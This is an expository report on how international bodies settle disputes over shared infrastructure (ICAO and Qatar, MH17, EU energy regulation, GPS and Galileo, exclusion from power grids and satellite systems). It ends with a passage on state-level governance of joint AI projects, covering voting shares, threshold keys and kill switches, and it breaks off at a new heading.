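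The Council rejected the objections in June 2018. Three of the four states were among its 36 members at the time but could not vote on their own dispute. Accepting an objection still required 19 votes, a majority of all 36, so abstaining had the same effect as voting against. The four states thought 17 votes should be enough, a majority of the 33 members that could vote. Either threshold would have produced the same result, because only four members voted for the objections, with 23 against and six abstaining.

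They appealed within days, and in July 2020 the ICJ unanimously rejected the appeal. The court reasoned that if a state could remove a case from the Council simply by choosing a defence from outside aviation law, the parties would control the Council's powers. On the second objection, the court saw no reasonable prospect of a settlement at the time Qatar filed its complaint, because the four states had urged the Council to discuss only safety at its July 2017 session and their officials had publicly refused to negotiate. In *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council*, Papić (2021) describes the court's judgment in a parallel case, under a separate agreement on transit rights, as nearly identical.

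The four states had also complained that the Council voted by secret ballot, without deliberating or giving reasons. The court did not consider this serious enough to overturn a decision that was legally correct. But it said it could review future decisions better if the Council explained them.

Three years after the closures, the Council was free to consider whether they were lawful, but it never ruled. After mediation by Kuwait and the United States, the five governments signed a declaration at Al-Ula in Saudi Arabia on 5 January 2021 that ended the boycott. Saudi Arabia had reopened its airspace to Qatar the evening before. The ICJ ruling may have added some pressure, but it did not require anyone to open a route.

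Qatar got its most lasting gain through ICAO's ordinary planning work. During the crisis, it had asked for its own flight information region. The Council agreed in principle in 2021 and approved the details in March 2022, after Qatar and its neighbours reached an agreement. The Doha region opened that September, and Qatar stopped delegating management of its airspace to Bahrain. Its neighbours can still close their own airspace.

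### The ruling against Russia over flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Australia and the Netherlands, which lost many citizens, brought a case against Russia under Article 84 in March 2022. The Council upheld their claims in May 2025. According to ICAO, this was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states. In earlier cases it had mostly ruled on preliminary objections and encouraged the parties to keep negotiating.

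The Council published its reasons to the parties on 30 June. It held that Russia had breached Article 3 bis, which requires states not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. AP (2025) reported that Russia appealed to the ICJ on 18 September, contesting the Council's jurisdiction, reading of the law, findings of fact and procedure.

Russia's main legal argument rests on Article 89, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in wartime. If the convention does not restrict what states do in an armed conflict, the Council had nothing to decide. The Council read the clause more narrowly, to mean that a state does not violate Article 3 bis if its use of force complies with the UN Charter or its military operations comply with the laws of war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, goes further, arguing that a state cannot use a war it started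 illegally to escape its obligations. Pezzano concedes that this would be hard to apply to MH17, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014.

The facts are also in dispute. The Council relied on reports by the Dutch Safety Board and an international criminal investigation team. The Netherlands, a party to the case, took part in both inquiries. Russia did not take part in the criminal investigation, and it withdrew from the ICAO proceedings in 2024. Foysal (2025), in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, expects the ICJ to re-examine both facts and law, which would be a first in an appeal from the Council, though perhaps with some deference to the Council's assessment of the evidence.

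The appeal was still open in November 2026. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reports in *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) that Russia intends to use the case to expose bias among the investigators and courts that held it responsible. Under Article 86 of the convention, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind, so Russia does not have to comply yet.

If Russia loses, the convention provides for two sanctions. States must keep out an airline that defies a final ruling, and ICAO's assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default. The first was designed for disputes about airlines and has little relevance to a case about a missile. Under the second, Russia would lose some influence but would not have to admit responsibility or compensate the families.

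### Power trade and the EU energy regulators

When national energy regulators in the EU disagree, the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) can decide for them, and EU courts can overturn its decisions. For example, electricity operators in a region jointly propose how to calculate the capacity available for trade across their borders, and the national regulators must agree on the proposal. If they cannot, ACER decides. Its director needs the support of two-thirds of the national regulators' representatives who are present, so no single country has a veto.

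One such decision concerned the Core region, which comprises 13 countries from France to Romania. The question was when a power line inside a country may limit trade between countries. Part of the power sold from one country to another flows through lines deep inside a third. For a single trade, the limit is

largest trade = capacity free for trade on the line / share of the trade that flows over it

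Suppose a line can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), domestic flows take up 700 MW, leaving 300 MW for trade, and 20 per cent of a cross-border trade passes over the line. The trade can be no larger than 300 / 0.2 = 1,500 MW. If the operator may not count this line when limiting trade, the trade can exceed 1,500 MW, and the operator has to relieve the line in some other way, such as paying a power station on one side of the line to produce less and one on the other side to produce more. Counting the line therefore protects the operator from these costs, at the expense of traders and consumers.

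Since 2019, EU law has limited this protection by requiring operators to make at least 70 per cent of a line's capacity available for trade between price zones. In the example, this would be 700 MW, enough for a trade of 3,500 MW. The operator would have to cut domestic flows from 700 MW to 300 MW.

The regulators failed to agree, and in February 2019 ACER imposed a method. An operator could count an internal line only after showing that this was economically better than redrawing price zones or changing power stations' output. The German regulator objected. Much of Germany's wind power is in the north and much of its industry is in the south, and the lines between them are often overloaded.

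The regulator first took its case to ACER's Board of Appeal, which dismissed it in under three months. The regulator then went to the EU's General Court, arguing, among other things, that ACER should have decided only the points on which regulators disagreed (MLex, 2022). The court annulled the Board's decision in September 2022, but the Board confirmed the method again in 2023. The regulator went back to court, this time alongside the German government, and won again on 1 October 2025.

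The CJEU's *The General Court annuls a decision of ACER* (2025) reports the ruling that, under EU law, an internal line counts if trade between zones significantly affects it, and that ACER had no right to add an economic test. Even if ACER's solution was more efficient, the legislature had chosen a different one. ACER could still appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

Electricity trading continued throughout. Operators have used the new calculation for day-ahead trade since June 2022, according to Mondo Visione's *ACER to amend its Decision on the long-term capacity calculation methodology*. An appeal does not normally suspend an ACER decision, whereas an appeal to the ICJ suspends most ICAO Council decisions. The EU rule prevents a losing party from blocking a common system just by going to court, but a party with a valid challenge may have to follow an unlawful rule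 for years.

ACER lost here, and it has to accept the result because EU law binds it. But the General Court could only strike down the decision, not write a new method, so the question went back to the same Board of Appeal, which gave the same answer as before.

### The bargain over GPS and Galileo signals

The United States and the EU had no common agency or court that could settle their dispute over satellite signals. Galileo's designers had placed one of its main signals on the same frequencies as M-code, the US armed forces' new encrypted signal. According to AIN's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007), the designers did not know at the time which frequencies M-code would use.

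The overlap mattered most in wartime, when US forces wanted to be able to jam open GPS signals and all Galileo signals but not M-code. A jammer fills a band of frequencies with noise, so jamming Galileo in a shared band would also disrupt M-code.

Engineers describe signals of this type by two numbers, *m* and *n*. The signal's code runs at *n* × 1.023 million steps a second. The satellite multiplies it by a regular square wave with a frequency of *m* × 1.023 megahertz (MHz), which pushes the power away from the centre frequency to both sides. The main band on each side then lies between

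(*m* − *n*) × 1.023 MHz and (*m* + *n*) × 1.023 MHz

from the centre, which is 1,575.42 MHz for both systems.

| Signal | *m*, *n* | Main band on each side of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| US M-code | 10, 5 | 5.1–15.3 MHz |
| Galileo open signal, as the EU wanted it | 1.5, 1.5 | 0–3.1 MHz |
| Galileo open signal, as agreed | 1, 1 | 0–2.0 MHz |
| Galileo encrypted signal, as agreed | 15, 2.5 | 12.8–17.9 MHz |

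Some power leaks outside these bands, so the separation is only partial. The EU wanted the wider open signal because it would give more accurate positions, but that signal came about 1 MHz closer to M-code. Times Higher Education's *EU and US fail to agree on interoperability of satellite navigation systems* (2004) reported in early February that talks in Washington had failed over this point. On 25 February the EU accepted the narrower signal. It also placed Galileo's encrypted service farther out. The encrypted signal still touches the edge of M-code's band, but it is centred where M-code's power falls to zero.

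The United States made concessions too. It accepted a rival system with an encrypted signal outside its control, and according to AIN, it may jam Galileo only under specific protocols. It also agreed to use the same basic open signal on future GPS satellites, so that one inexpensive receiver could combine both systems. The *Joint Statement between the European Commission (EC) and the United States* (2004) left room to improve the design, and in 2007 the two sides adopted a refined version that recovered some of the accuracy the EU had given up.

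The EU authorised negotiations in September 1999, and the parties signed the agreement in June 2004. The formal steps took even longer. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2011) came almost seven years after the signing. Galileo had no satellites in orbit in 2004, so the EU could change its signals by revising the design. A few years later, the same change would have meant replacing hardware in space.

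Nobody could have forced the EU to move its signals, but if both sides had kept to their plans, each system would have interfered with the other. Most EU members also belonged to NATO, and their own forces stood to benefit from a working M-code, so the US State Department (2004) said that NATO, as well as the United States, needed the signals to be separated.

### Whether technical bodies keep politics out

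In June 2017 some members of the ICAO Council argued that the Council should stay out of the dispute over Qatar. The Nigerian representative called ICAO a technical body that had to serve air transport regardless of political differences. The contingency routes partly support this view. Specialists arranged them in about two months, although the governments had no diplomatic relations and could not agree on anything else.

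But the four states also wanted the Council to treat the matter as purely technical. In their paper for the July session, they asked it to discuss only urgent safety questions. The Saudi mission had already announced that ICAO would not address political issues "for lack of jurisdiction", according to Arab News' *International Aviation Council rejects Qatar’s request to intervene in Gulf conflict* (2017). The closures stayed in force as long as nobody ruled on them, so a Council that avoided politics helped the states that had imposed them. Outsiders also could not easily tell whether Bahrain's "operational challenges" were a real obstacle or a polite refusal.

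When the Council does rule, its members vote on instructions from their governments and need not know much international law, as Gevorgian, one of the ICJ judges in the Qatar case, points out in *Declaration of Judge Gevorgian* (2020). The ICJ itself said that the power to settle disputes does not make the Council a court.

EU law requires energy regulators to be independent of their governments, which makes ACER a better test of the claim. National interests still showed in the Core dispute, where the German regulator and the German government were on the same side. They also showed in the dispute over a related ACER decision on who pays to relieve overloaded lines. Regulators or grid operators from France, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland challenged that decision, and the General Court annulled the Board of Appeal's decision in September 2024, as the CJEU's *Electricity transmission*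 (2024) reports. The parties argued about formulas and thresholds that determined which country's consumers would pay.

Politics also entered the satellite negotiations, since the choice of signal determined whether the United States could deny Galileo to an enemy. The negotiators succeeded because one design met this demand and still gave Europe an independent system. Similarly, the air traffic specialists could route Qatari flights over the high seas, but they had no technical answer to whether Qatar's neighbours could close their own airspace. The countries' leaders had to end that dispute.

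## What happens when a member is shut out or leaves

Qatar's neighbours closed their airspace to it in 2017, but Qatar stayed in ICAO and eventually obtained its own flight information region through it. Other states have left a shared system or been shut out of it. The European Union excluded Britain and China from the sensitive parts of Galileo. The Baltic states chose to leave the grid run from Moscow. Uzbekistan cut off Tajikistan after it took more than its share of electricity. How much the outsider suffered depended largely on whether it could get the same service elsewhere.

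### Britain and Galileo

British companies did some of the most demanding work on Galileo. Surrey Satellite Technology built GIOVE-A, the test satellite launched in December 2005, and later the navigation equipment for 34 operational satellites. Airbus engineers in Portsmouth worked on the satellites' ground control system, and the EU placed its backup security monitoring centre at Swanwick in southern England.

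After the 2016 referendum, Britain wanted to leave the EU but remain in Galileo, its satellite navigation system. The European Commission said it would deny Britain the encrypted signal because sharing sensitive security information with a non-member raised legal problems, according to the AFP report *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav contracts* (2018). The rules requiring non-members to negotiate access dated from 2011, when Britain was a member. In June 2018 the European Space Agency, to which Britain still belongs, agreed to buy the next phase of the system on terms that barred British companies. Guto Bebb, a junior British defence minister, accused the Commission of using Galileo as a "negotiating tactic".

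The Commission's security argument had some merit. A company that works on the encrypted service learns its weak points, and after Brexit the EU would have less legal control over a British company. But British engineers already knew much of the design, and most EU members were Britain's allies in NATO. Many people therefore expected a compromise. In *Britain risks being excluded from EU's Galileo navigation system*, Armstrong quotes the space journalist Peter de Selding, who had "little doubt" that the United States, Norway and eventually Britain would get access to the encrypted signal.

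The trade agreement of December 2020 did not include one. Agence Europe's *United Kingdom will no longer participate in European Galileo and EGNOS programmes* describes what Britain kept and lost:

| Part of the programme | Britain's position |
|---|---|
| Galileo's open signals | Free use continues |
| Galileo's encrypted signal | No access |
| New EU satellite navigation contracts | Closed to companies based in Britain |
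| EGNOS safety service, mainly for aircraft | Ended on 25 June 2021 |
| Membership of ESA | Continues |

Pilots noticed the loss of EGNOS first. This European system broadcasts corrections to GPS and warns when the signal is unreliable. Aircraft can use it to descend towards a runway in poor visibility without expensive radio equipment on the ground. FLYER's *UK stance on satellite positioning criticised* calls the end of these landing approaches the immediate impact of leaving. The satellites still covered Britain, but the agreements that allowed pilots to rely on them had lapsed.

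In August 2018 the British government set aside £92 million to design its own navigation system. Published estimates put the cost of building one at £3–5 billion, and ministers dropped the plan in September 2020, before ordering any satellites. Two years later the House of Commons Defence Committee called the government's approach "woeful" (Savage, *Defence Committee calls UK ‘third-rank space power'*). By then Britain had also repealed its domestic rules for Galileo's encrypted signal (UK Government, *The Public Regulated Service (Galileo) (Revocation) Regulations 2022*, 2022).

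A House of Lords committee suggested in November 2025 that Britain look into rejoining. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords UK Engagement with Space Committee* (2026) said it had no plans to do so. The public could still use the open signal, and the armed forces had the secure GPS service. Britain is instead funding backups that do not depend on navigation satellites. The navigation chapter of the UK Government's *UK Space Strategy* (2026), excerpted at length in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), lists £248 million for a national timing centre and £71 million for eLoran, a network of ground transmitters whose strong, low-frequency signals are hard to jam. Together they cost about a tenth of the lowest estimate for a British Galileo. They protect Britain against the failure of every satellite system, but they do not provide a worldwide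 signal.

The strategy estimates that a single day without satellite navigation would cost Britain £1.4 billion. Exclusion from Galileo caused no such loss, because the open signals continued. Britain lost industrial contracts, its vote on how Galileo develops, and a military signal independent of the United States. Losing the military signal was slow to matter because the encrypted service was delayed. *Europe's Galileo Secure Service Start Slips* (Wall) reported that the EU had missed its 2025 target for declaring the service operational, and *Euspa Reshapes Its Structure For Round-the-clock Government Services* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that it was still only approaching initial operating capability in July 2026.

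The EU lost experienced suppliers and had to move the backup security centre to Spain. But it had other companies to choose from, and in January 2021 it picked Airbus in Germany and Thales Alenia Space in Italy to build the next generation of satellites. Wall attributes the encrypted service's delay to unfinished paperwork. The satellites and ground equipment were already in place, so the lack of British suppliers does not seem to have caused the delay.

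### China, Galileo and BeiDou

China joined Galileo in October 2003 and promised €200 million. The Europeans wanted money and customers, and China wanted technology and a say in a system that the United States did not control. Chinese companies and institutes received contracts, mostly for applications such as receivers and services for fishing fleets, but they had no access to the encrypted signal or the security work.

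China's position weakened further at the end of 2006, when an EU agency took over from the joint undertaking that had managed Galileo's development phase. China had a place in the joint undertaking, but countries outside the Union had no vote in the agency. After private investors failed to agree on terms, the EU then decided to pay for the satellites from public funds, so it had less need of Chinese money. In the end, China spent only a fraction of what it had promised.

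China already had the beginnings of an alternative when it was excluded from Galileo. It had launched two satellites of its own regional system, BeiDou, in 2000, and its armed forces wanted independence from GPS for reasons unrelated to Europe. The exclusion removed a reason to rely on Galileo instead, but it did not create BeiDou. In April 2007 China launched the first satellite of a much more ambitious version. Some of the technology was European, including atomic clocks bought from the Swiss company that supplied Galileo's. BeiDou offered a regional service by the end of 2012, four years before Galileo's first services, and covered the whole world by 2020.

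The 2007 satellite also broadcast on frequencies that Europe had planned to use for its encrypted signal. Galileo's encrypted signal has its lower main band between 12.8 and 17.9 MHz below the common centre frequency of 1,575.42 MHz. The BeiDou signal is centred on 1,561.098 MHz, which is 14.3 MHz below that point, and extends about 2 MHz to each side. It therefore occupies the range from 12.3 to 16.4 MHz below the centre, and the overlap is

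(16.4 − 12.8) / (17.9 − 12.8) ≈ 70 per cent of Galileo's lower band

Receivers can still tell the Chinese and European signals apart because each uses a different code. But in a war, European forces could not jam the Chinese signal without also damaging their own. Europe had put the United States in the same position a few years earlier and moved its signal after Washington objected, but China did not move its signal. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates the use of radio frequencies, can deal with harmful interference between systems but does not guarantee any country the ability to jam another's signal. Talks continued into the mid-2010s, and China's newest BeiDou satellites still broadcast on the disputed frequency.

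Keeping China out cost Europe little money and protected its encrypted service, but Europe lost the influence that comes with a partner's dependence. In 2003 China might have accepted limits on its signals in return for a larger role in Galileo. Once China had its own satellites in orbit, Europe had little to offer it. China spent much more to build a global system, and in return got an encrypted signal that no foreign government can withhold.

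### How the Baltic states left the Russian-run grid

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania owned their power lines and ran their own control rooms, but until February 2025 their grids were synchronised with those of Russia and Belarus. Although the three countries had joined the EU and NATO in 2004, a dispatch centre in Moscow still controlled the frequency of their electricity, and Russian power stations supplied most of the reserves that held it at 50 hertz. Russia never cut them off, but if it had done so without warning, they might have had a blackout, because a small grid is much harder to keep stable than a large one.

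The reason is inertia. The heavy rotating parts of generators store energy, and when a power station fails, this energy fills the gap for the first few seconds while the machines slow down. The frequency initially falls at a rate of

rate of fall = *L* · 50 / (2 · *E*)

in hertz per second, where *L* is the lost power in megawatts and *E* is the energy stored in all the rotating machines, in megawatt-seconds. Suppose a small grid stores 10,000 megawatt-seconds and loses 400 MW. Its frequency falls by 1 hertz per second, so after one second it reaches 49 hertz, at which point automatic devices in continental Europe begin to cut off consumers. With twice the stored energy, the reserves have two seconds to respond. In a grid that stores 1,000,000 megawatt-seconds, the same loss lowers the frequency by only 0.01 hertz per second.

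The Baltic operators therefore bought synchronous condensers, which are large spinning machines that burn no fuel. The grid keeps them turning, and they release some of their stored energy when the frequency drops and help control voltage. The programme provided for nine of them, three in each country, along with new lines, control systems and batteries. It cost about €1.6 billion, of which the EU paid roughly three quarters. The operators also had to start buying the reserves that Russia had supplied, which adds to their costs every year.

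Political preparation took even longer than the engineering. The three prime ministers set the goal in 2007, but the governments did not agree on the route through Poland until 2018. In April 2023 Lithuania disconnected its grid from its neighbours for several hours to test whether it could run alone. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the three governments brought the date forward from the end of 2025 to February 2025. Their operators gave notice in July 2024 that they would not renew the agreement with Russia and Belarus, which expired on 7 February 2025.

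On the morning of 8 February they disconnected the last lines to the east. For about 29 hours the three countries ran as an island, connected to Finland, Sweden and Poland only by direct-current links, which can carry power without keeping the grids on either side in step. The engineers used this time to test how the frequency responded when they changed the output of power stations and links. One of the planned links, a cable between Estonia and Finland, had been out of service since Christmas, when, according to Finnish investigators, a tanker dragged its anchor over it. The island remained stable, and on the afternoon of 9 February it joined the continental European grid through the line from Lithuania to Poland.

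Russia had also prepared for the exit, which cut off Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland. It had built new power stations there and practised running the local grid alone. Neither side could use the separation to cause the other a blackout. But the Baltic states now depend on a single alternating-current connection to Poland, and a second is not due until about 2030. If the connection fails before then, their grid will again have to run on its own.

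### The emergency connection of Ukraine and Moldova

Ukraine and Moldova also shared the Russian-run frequency. In the early hours of 24 February 2022, they disconnected for a planned three-day trial of isolated operation. Russia invaded a few hours later, and they could not reconnect.

They had been preparing to join the continental grid since 2017, with 2023 as the target. Part of western Ukraine had already been synchronized with the rest of Europe for two decades. Within days of the invasion, Ukraine's operator, Ukrenergo, asked for an immediate connection. The minutes of a meeting on 3 March, published as ENTSO-E's *20th System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (SO ESC)* (2022), record that a task force would list the technical conditions for connecting sooner than planned. The main concern was stability, because when two large grids are joined by relatively few lines, power can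 start to swing back and forth between them, and the swings may grow until lines disconnect.

The continental operators made the connection on 16 March, about three weeks after the disconnection. They allowed no commercial trade until the end of June, then opened the lines to it in small steps. The studies, measurements and much of the equipment were the work of the previous five years, so the speed of the connection is a weak argument for improvising in a crisis, although it is sometimes used as one. The operators also took a risk they would not have accepted in peacetime, since a failure in a country under bombardment could now disturb their own grids.

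The Baltic states and Ukraine each left one shared power system for another rather than becoming self-sufficient. They exchanged a dominant partner they feared for a group in which no single country controls the frequency. Without a neighboring group willing to accept them, they would have had to build far larger reserves and run their grids permanently in isolation.

### Overuse in the Central Asian grid

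Soviet planners built one grid for southern Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Mountainous Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan have dams, and the others have coal and gas. In summer, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan released water for irrigation downstream and sent their neighbours the electricity it generated. In winter, when they needed to save water, their neighbours supplied them with fuel and power. Moscow decided on the exchange and covered the costs.

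After 1991 the republics became separate states with separate budgets. Downstream countries began to charge world prices for fuel, and upstream countries responded by releasing more water in winter to heat their own homes, which left less for the fields in summer. A dispatch centre in Tashkent still coordinated the grid. Its staff could see which country took more power than agreed, but they could not make it pay or use less. Each winter, a country short of fuel or water could take electricity from its neighbours by failing to generate enough of its own.

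Turkmenistan left the shared power grid in 2003. In autumn 2009 Uzbekistan, which accused Tajikistan of taking power without permission, announced that it would also withdraw. Uzbekistan's southern province had previously received power through Tajikistan, but Uzbekistan had since completed a high-voltage line to the province inside its own territory. It could therefore cut the Tajik connections without cutting off power to its own people. Uzbekistan remained connected to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, so in practice its withdrawal expelled Tajikistan.

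Tajikistan had no other large supplier and rationed electricity through several winters. The World Bank estimated in 2012 that winter shortages cost it about 3 per cent of its national income a year. The separation did not cause all of this, since Tajikistan had already suffered a severe shortage in the winter of 2007–08. In summer it let water run past its turbines because it could not sell the power. Uzbekistan lost access to that cheap summer electricity, and to power from dams that can raise output within minutes when another plant fails.

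The rest of the grid remained vulnerable after one member was cut off. On 25 January 2022, a disturbance in the southern part of the system suddenly drew a large amount of power through the long line connecting the south to northern Kazakhstan and Russia. Automatic equipment disconnected the line to protect it, and the south lost its main source of backup power. Millions of people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan lost power, including in Almaty, Bishkek and Tashkent. Kazakhstan's grid operator blamed an imbalance in its neighbours' grids, while Uzbekistan's energy ministry initially blamed a fault in Kazakhstan.

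By then relations with Tajikistan had improved. Shavkat Mirziyoyev, who became Uzbekistan's president in 2016, dropped his predecessor's hostility to Tajik dams, and Uzbekistan began buying Tajik electricity again in 2018. The Asian Development Bank provided $35 million for the reconnection, largely for devices that automatically separate the two grids if a fault on one side threatens the other. Tajikistan's grid began operating in sync with its neighbours' grids again in 2024. The devices reduce the harm one country can cause another, but they do not determine what a country must pay when it takes too much electricity.

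### When the threat of expulsion works

Expulsion deters a member only to the extent that the member would be worse off outside. A state that could gain by breaking the rules has reason to keep them if

gain from breaking the rules < chance of expulsion × (value of membership − value of best substitute)

Suppose membership is worth 100 to a state, its best substitute is worth 20, and it expects a 50% chance of expulsion if it cheats. The state then has reason not to cheat for any gain below 40. If it builds a substitute worth 80, the threat of expulsion deters it only from cheating for gains below 10.

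Threats also affect whether a state builds the substitute. In the example, a better substitute saves it 60 if the others shut it out. If the substitute costs 15, it is worth building once the state thinks the chance of being shut out is above one in four. Each threat or actual exclusion raises that estimate, even among members who have done nothing wrong, so the threat works less well the more often the group uses it.

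The Baltic states fit this reasoning closely. Russia's control over their grid frequency was strongest while they had no other grid to join, and Russia's use of energy as a weapon against Ukraine convinced them that ending that control was worth €1.6 billion. China fits only in part, because it had launched its first satellites before Europe shut it out.

Tajikistan is a clear counter-example. It had no good substitute, so the threat should have been most effective there, but it did not stop the unauthorised use of power that Uzbekistan complained about. A government whose people are freezing may take the power anyway, because the gain is enormous and it cannot afford to comply. Kosovo's operator similarly lacked the money to buy the missing power in 2018. In such cases, a credit line or an emergency supply at a fixed price might prevent more overuse than a harsher penalty would.

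The reasoning also leaves out the burden that expulsion puts on those who carry it out. Uzbekistan had to build a power line around Tajikistan before it could cut the country off. The continental European operators could not have disconnected Kosovo and Serbia in 2018 without harming millions of people who had no part in the dispute. Members are unlikely to believe a threat that would hurt everyone, whereas the EU could withhold encryption keys from Britain with almost no effect on other users.

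Exclusion does not always lead the outsider to build a rival. Britain gave up on one because it could already use the secure American signal, and it accepted dependence on one ally. Others have negotiated access. University of Leicester's *UK-EU space cooperation for European strategic autonomy* points to Norway, which is outside the EU, as a model of access to the encrypted signal in return for following security rules and contributing money. Canada may be taking the same route. It signed agreements on space with the EU on 30 October 2026, and a Tech Times article in RNTF's *Canada Opens Formal Talks on Galileo Access as Arctic GPS Accuracy Degrades* (2026) describes them as opening talks on the encrypted signal. An unnamed Canadian expert quoted by RNTF denies this and says the cooperation concerns ground stations and more accurate positioning.

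## Proposals for joint control of advanced AI

The members of a joint AI project have most reason to fear the one that hosts the data centres. Expulsion is a weak threat against that member, because it could continue alone with a copy of the weights. Proposals for joint control therefore include other restraints, such as votes the host cannot win alone, keys it holds only part of, and switches that let others disable its machines. Some people would instead have the weaker countries build their own AI together, or have companies keep developing it under foreign shareholders or inspectors.

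### Votes in Intelsat and in a nine-founder project

The most detailed voting scheme comes from Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how the United States kept control of Intelsat while giving its allies some influence. They are interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

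Votes in Intelsat depended on each country's expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1 per cent, and a cap on newcomers' votes guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen types of important decision required the US votes plus another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. Those three countries could supply that share, so Europe alone could only delay these decisions. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

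The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Negotiators finished the interim agreements within two years of the US law that started the process, and promised to renegotiate. From 1973, new agreements capped the US vote at 40 per cent, and Intelsat took over management from COMSAT, an American company, by 1979. The United States had given up later influence in exchange for control of the early choices, such as the type of satellite.

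MacAskill and Hadshar think a similar trade might work for AI, though they note that the United States may refuse if it expects its lead to grow. The allies could also rely less on the promise to renegotiate, because a country that used its early control to build AI far ahead of everyone else's might have little reason to give up that control on schedule. But the United States needs its allies more than it did in 1964, because it depends on Taiwan's TSMC for advanced chips and on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make them.

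MacAskill went on to draft a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as unfinished work and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. The nine founders would be the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and no member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations outside the project without its approval. Votes would follow ownership:

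| Holder | Share of ownership |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries that keep to the rules | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, so it could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or deploying it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore veto any major decision but could not pass one alone. To reach two-thirds of the votes, it would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders would have 15 between them, so it would need nearly all of them or the support of later investors.

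The treaty text in the plan's appendix omits the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission may be an oversight, but it could remove the allies' protection entirely, because companies can buy shares but get no voting rights. If companies bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and non-voting shares were excluded from the count, 78 points would remain. The US would hold 52 of those, exactly two-thirds, and could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The plan does not specify how to count non-voting shares, though this would matter much less if the founders' test applied.

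### How a threshold key works

MacAskill worries that the United States might ignore the voting rules and take over the data centres once AGI exists. He therefore proposes encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and distributing the parts among the nine founders so that at least six would have to act together to unlock them.

Engineers can do this with a threshold key. First, a computer encrypts the weights with a key, which is a long random number. Without the key, the file is useless. The computer then splits the key by a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest form the method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The computer picks a random slope, say 5, and calculates points on the line

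y = 7 + 5x

The holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 12, 17 and 22, and the computer deletes the key and the slope. If the first and third holders meet, they can work out the slope as (22 − 12) / (3 − 1) = 5 and the key as 12 − 5 = 7. A single holder has one point, and lines through that point can lead to any key at all. (Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, which ensures that one share reveals nothing.)

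To require six holders instead of two, the computer uses a curve with six unknown numbers:

y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each of the nine founders gets one point on the curve. Any six points determine it, and five do not.

Each founder's share of the key has the same weight, so New Zealand's counts as much as that of the United States. The nine founders can form 84 groups of six, 28 of which exclude the United States. The United States could veto a vote to release the weights, but it could not stop six other founders from unlocking them. Those six would also have somewhere to run the model, since half the project's computing capacity would be outside the United States. Any four founders could keep the weights locked even after a majority had voted to use them.

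The mismatch is easy to fix. The project could encrypt the weights twice, give the United States one key, and split the other among the remaining eight founders so that any five can rebuild it. Unlocking the weights would then require the United States and five other founders. This would probably make the plan easier for Washington to accept.

Weights are harder to protect while they are in use. Chips compute with the unencrypted numbers, so a data centre running a model ordinarily holds a readable copy in memory, which is constantly updated during training. Anyone who controls the machines can try to save that copy elsewhere, and if they succeed, the founders' shares of the key no longer protect the model. The key therefore works best for a finished model in storage and offers little protection in the case MacAskill fears, where the host takes over data centres already running AGI. Chips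 that decrypt the weights only inside a sealed component would help, but the other founders would have to trust the chip's designer and a host with physical access to the chip.

Galileo does not have this problem to the same degree. Its encrypted signal is a continuing service, so a receiver that no longer gets valid keys eventually stops working, whereas a copied model can be run without anything further from its owner.

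### Kill switches in the founders' hands

For this reason the 2026 plan also puts kill switches in the data centres and gives the leaders of all the founding members access to them. It does not specify whether one founder may act alone. If so, the powers would be distributed as follows:

| Action | Who must agree | Can the US do it alone? | Can the US prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decision | More than half the votes | Yes | Yes |
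| Major decision | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | No | Yes |
| Unlocking the weights | Six founders | No | No |
| Shutting down the data centres | Any one founder | Yes | No |

If each founder could halt the whole project alone, even the smallest could do so during an unrelated dispute. Requiring several founders to act together would prevent this, but it would also give a host more time to seize the machines and disconnect the switches.

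A kill switch that reaches only a country's own data centres cannot shut down AI in foreign ones. When the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026, Hale (2026) raised this objection in the headline of *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in*, saying that superintelligences built in the United States would overtake Britain anyway. One proposal is meant to address this by having rivals hold the switches to each other's machines.

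### Mutually assured compute destruction

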